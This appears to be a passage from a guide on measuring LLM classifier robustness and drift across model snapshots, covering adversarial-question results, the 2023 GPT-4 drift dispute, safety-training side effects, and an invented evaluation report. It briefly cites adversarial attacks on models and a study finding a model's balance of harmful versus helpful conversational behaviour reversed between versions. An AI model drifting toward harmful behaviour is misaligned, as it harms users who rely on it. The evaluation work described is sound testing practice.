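The alias gpt-4 kept pointing to gpt-4-0613, so it is a useful comparison. If its scores had jumped in the same week, the cause would have been something other than a new snapshot, such as a change in the serving software or the test script.

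### Results with altered questions

A team with a fixed template needs the results for clean instructions and adversarial questions. These are the published relative drops on film reviews, zero-shot:

| Model | Relative drop by snapshot, oldest first |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.5, 45.0 and 28.0 percent |
| GPT-4 | 28.6, 27.8, 26.0 and 46.2 percent |
| GPT-4o | 29.7, 28.8 and 31.8 percent |

There is no steady improvement within any family. The fourth GPT-4 snapshot, from April 2024, did markedly worse than the three before it.

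These figures are weaker evidence than those for altered instructions because the clean and adversarial questions were not matched pairs. This can make the results badly misleading, as on RTE, one of the sentence-pair tasks. In the few-shot test with only the question altered, all seven GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots had a relative drop of exactly 19.7 percent, while most of the Llama models had a gain of exactly 24.6 percent.

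Different models don't lose identical amounts by chance. Both numbers would appear if the scoring program had recorded one label for every GPT reply and the other for every Llama reply, and if the first label made up about 55 percent of the clean items and 45 percent of the altered ones. The apparent drop would then be 1 − 45/55, apart from rounding, and would measure only the mix of labels in the two collections.

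### How an upgrade can make a classifier worse

OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed between snapshots, so Liu and colleagues tested one possible cause on an open model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 examples meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Afterwards it refused far more often; under one kind of attack, its refusal rate rose from 16.9 to 86.3 percent.

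After the training, the model's zero-shot score on film reviews fell from 83.8 to 52.2 percent, and its score on MNLI fell from 57.7 to 38.3 percent. Scores on two other tasks rose, but they started at 1.9 and 5.3 percent, so low that the original model can rarely have given a permitted label. The experiment shows that training a model for one purpose can unintentionally make it worse at classification. Without counts of invalid outputs, we can't tell whether the trained model understood the reviews less well or only answered in different words.

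### The dispute over ChatGPT's drift

In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, at a temperature of 0.1. On the prime-number test, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

GPT-4's average reply also shrank, from 638 characters to 4. The prompt told the model to think step by step, and the June version had stopped doing so. It answered "composite" for 98.7 percent of the numbers (the paper gives 99.7, but its two figures add up to 98.7). Half of the numbers were prime, so it was right on almost every composite number and on only 2.4 percent of the primes. Its measured accuracy could therefore have been anywhere from almost zero to almost perfect, depending on the share of primes in the test. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised the study's first version,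 had noticed a similar pattern.

When the prompt asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-4's accuracy fell much less, from 59.6 to 51.0 percent. Most of the larger drop therefore came from the missing reasoning. This test can't show whether the model had become worse at arithmetic.

The scoring of the programming task was more contentious. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and sent each whole reply to an automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed fell from 52 to 10 percent. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the reply invalid as a program. With those marks removed, the share passing rose from 52 to 70 percent instead.

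Each score is right for a different reader. A company whose software ran the replies directly would have seen its product break in June. Someone who wanted to know whether GPT-4 could still program would have been misled by the fall to 10 percent. Chen and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the prompt asked for code only, so ignoring it was a real change for the worse. That is a fair claim about following instructions, but they should not have reported the first score alone.

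The most useful result for prompted classifiers is a smaller one about answer format. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June. The June version still gave the answer in brackets, but with a capital letter. A case-sensitive rule for reading labels would have counted nearly every June answer as a failure, while a rule that ignores case would have missed the change.

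The study also measured how much answers varied between runs of the same version, a check that many later studies lack. On a set of opinion questions, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Asking the March version twice changed 2.8 percent of its answers, and asking the June version twice changed 7.0 percent, so ordinary variation between runs explains only a small part of the difference. On medical exam questions, 12.2 percent of GPT-4's answers changed, but its accuracy fell by only 4.2 points because most of the changes cancelled out.

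### Later studies of drift

Two test dates can't show whether a model changed once or drifted gradually. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them daily. Chen and colleagues report that most of the changes it found in benchmark performance were below 5 percent. They found larger changes on their own tasks, perhaps because several of those tasks depended heavily on the form of the reply.

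More recent work looks mainly at behaviour other than classification. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A 2026 study by Naser traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models.

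*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises these studies and the two from 2023 for not reporting their resolution, the smallest change they could reliably detect. The sample-size formula from the section on uncertainty gives this figure for a classifier. If two versions differ in correctness on 7 percent of 500 clean messages, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true change of √(7.85 × 0.07/500), or 3.3 points. A report of "no drift" from such a test would not rule out a loss of two or three points.

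### Comparing two versions

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before they switch. For a robustness test, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start as soon as the provider announces a shutdown date, while both versions are still available.
2. Request each version by its dated name.
3. Run both on the same frozen pairs, with the same template, settings and reading rule.
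4. Mix the requests for both versions in one shuffled queue.
5. Run each version at least twice on the clean and altered messages.
6. Compare the versions message by message, separately for clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the drop.

The evaluator needs to run the old version again, even if its earlier results are available, because the provider may have changed its serving software since the first test, which could alter how the old version behaves. If the original replies are on file, the evaluator can compare them with the old version's new replies to test whether the dated name has always referred to the same system.

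If the new version doesn't accept the old settings, the evaluator needs to rerun the old version with settings as close as possible to the new ones. The first comparison should also keep the old template, even if the provider recommends different prompts for the new model, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model or the prompt caused the change. The evaluator can then test a revised template as a separate candidate.

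Suppose the support desk's classifier has to move to a new version. These are invented results for the same 500 messages:

| | Old version | New version | Change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.0 percent | 93.0 percent | 3.0 points | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| Perturbed accuracy | 84.0 percent | 86.0 percent | 2.0 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| Accuracy drop | 6.0 points | 7.0 points | 1.0 point | −1.9 to 3.9 |

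The three changes are linked by

change in drop = change in clean accuracy − change in perturbed accuracy.

The drop grew by a point only because the new version improved more on clean messages than on messages with typos, so this result gives the team no reason to stay with the old version.

The evaluator calculates the intervals from the differences between the versions on each message. On clean text, the new version was right and the old one wrong for 25 messages, and the reverse was true for 10. For the change in the drop, the evaluator subtracts the old version's score on each message from the new version's, as in the earlier comparison of classifiers A and C. The difference was 1 for 30 messages, −1 for 25 and 0 for the rest. At that level of disagreement, 500 pairs are enough to reliably detect a change of about 4 points in the drop, but detecting a 1-point change would take about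 8,600 pairs.

The repeat runs show how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation. If two runs of the old version differ in correctness on 10 of the clean messages, the change of version caused most of the 35 differences between versions. If two runs of the same version differ on 30, ordinary variation may explain most of the 35.

Sometimes the old version disappears before anyone can run the comparison. If its replies were stored, the evaluator can score them again with the current reading rule and compare them with the new version's replies, but can't rule out a change in conditions between the two dates. Without stored replies, the evaluator can't make even this weaker comparison. In autumn 2026, someone on OpenAI's community forum was looking for outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 that other people had saved.

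### Why old adversarial inputs lose force

Frozen pairs with random typos stay useful from one model version to the next, because the typos don't depend on either model's answers. An adversarial search, however, keeps inputs because a particular model got them wrong, and a new model may fail on other inputs.

Suppose a search finds 100 messages that the old version mislabels, and the new version mislabels 60 of them. The old version scores zero on this set because the set contains only its errors, so almost any other model would do better, even one that is no more robust. A new search with the same attack and query budget might find 100 errors in the new version just as easily.

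Old inputs can weaken for two further reasons. Once they are public, they can end up in a later model's training data, with or without their labels. A provider may also fix the specific weakness an attack used and leave similar ones in place. In either case, the new version improves more on the published inputs than it does in general.

The evidence that this happens is suggestive but mixed. GPT-4 was less accurate on average on *DecodingTrust*'s newer items than on AdvGLUE, which fits this explanation. But Liu and colleagues found that the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o still had a relative drop of 31.8 percent on AdvGLUE's film reviews, which dated from 2021. Part of that drop may be due to the unmatched clean items. Liu and colleagues didn't search for new inputs, mainly because querying the GPT models for weeks was too expensive. Their results therefore show whether known inputs still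 work on later versions, but give little evidence of how well those versions would withstand a new attack.

An evaluator should keep the old adversarial set so that results remain comparable over time, and build a fresh one from messages written since the last test, using the same constraints and label checks. The evaluator then runs the old and new versions of the classifier on both sets. If the new version does much better on the old inputs but no better on the fresh ones, it has probably learned the old inputs or become able to handle those particular attacks without becoming more robust overall. To compare the versions' resistance to attack, the evaluator searches for adversarial inputs against each version separately, starting from the same source messages and using equal search budgets.

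### A filled-in report

A report needs enough detail for someone outside the project to tell what the evaluator measured and whether the result still applies. The example below covers the original 500-pair test. Its model name and entries are all invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Typos in about one word in ten lowered accuracy from 90.0 to 84.0 percent, a drop of 6.0 points (95 percent interval 3.0 to 9.0). Correct labels for safety complaints fell from 20 to 8 out of 25. |
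| Scope | English messages to one shop's support desk, July and August 2026, in proportion to traffic. Four labels, one template, random typos only. No adversarial search. |
| Model | Snapshot example-model-2026-05-12 on the provider's own service, by dated name in every request. No shutdown date announced by 15 September 2026. |
| Test dates | 14 and 15 September 2026, clean and altered messages in one shuffled queue. |
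| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 20 output tokens, reasoning off, no added system instruction. |
| Prompt | Zero-shot template A, version 3, chosen on 300 other messages. Full text and checksum on file. |
| Reading rule | Accept a reply that contains exactly one permitted label as a whole phrase. Ignore case. |
| Test set | Version 1.0, checksum on file. People relabelled every altered message, and the evaluator removed 14 of 514 pairs. Another 31 short messages got no typo and stayed in. |
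| Perturbation | Keyboard typos at 10 percent of words, generator version 2.1, seed 1729. Code on file. |
| Counts | Right both times 405, lost 45, gained 15, wrong both times 35. |
| Lost and gained by class | Order questions 12 and 9, refund requests 13 and 4, cancellations 8 and 2, safety complaints 12 and 0. |
| Repeat run | Correctness changed on 10 clean and 14 altered messages. |
| Invalid outputs | 2 clean and 9 altered, counted as errors. Without them, the drop is 4.8 points. |
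| Stored material | Every prompt and raw reply, with times, request numbers and any version details the service returned. Personal details removed. |
| Retest when | The provider announces a shutdown, the team changes the template, labels, settings or reading rule, real messages contain clearly more typos, or a weekly run of the 500 clean messages has 10 fewer correct answers than the original. |

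The claim should include the safety complaints because the overall drop doesn't show them. Stating the scope is just as important, because this test isn't evidence about other languages, deliberate attacks or another template.

Raw replies are worth storing because the evaluator can apply a new reading rule to them even after the model is no longer available. Stored labels alone would not have shown that GPT-4's programs in June 2023 failed because of formatting marks.

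The repeat run sets the threshold for the weekly check. If 10 messages change correctness between identical runs and each is equally likely to change either way, the net change has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3 messages. A loss of 10 correct answers is about three standard deviations, which chance should rarely produce even over a year of weekly checks. A smaller loss that lasts for several weeks is also a reason to repeat the full test, because the weekly run contains no typos and can't show whether the drop in accuracy from typos has changed.
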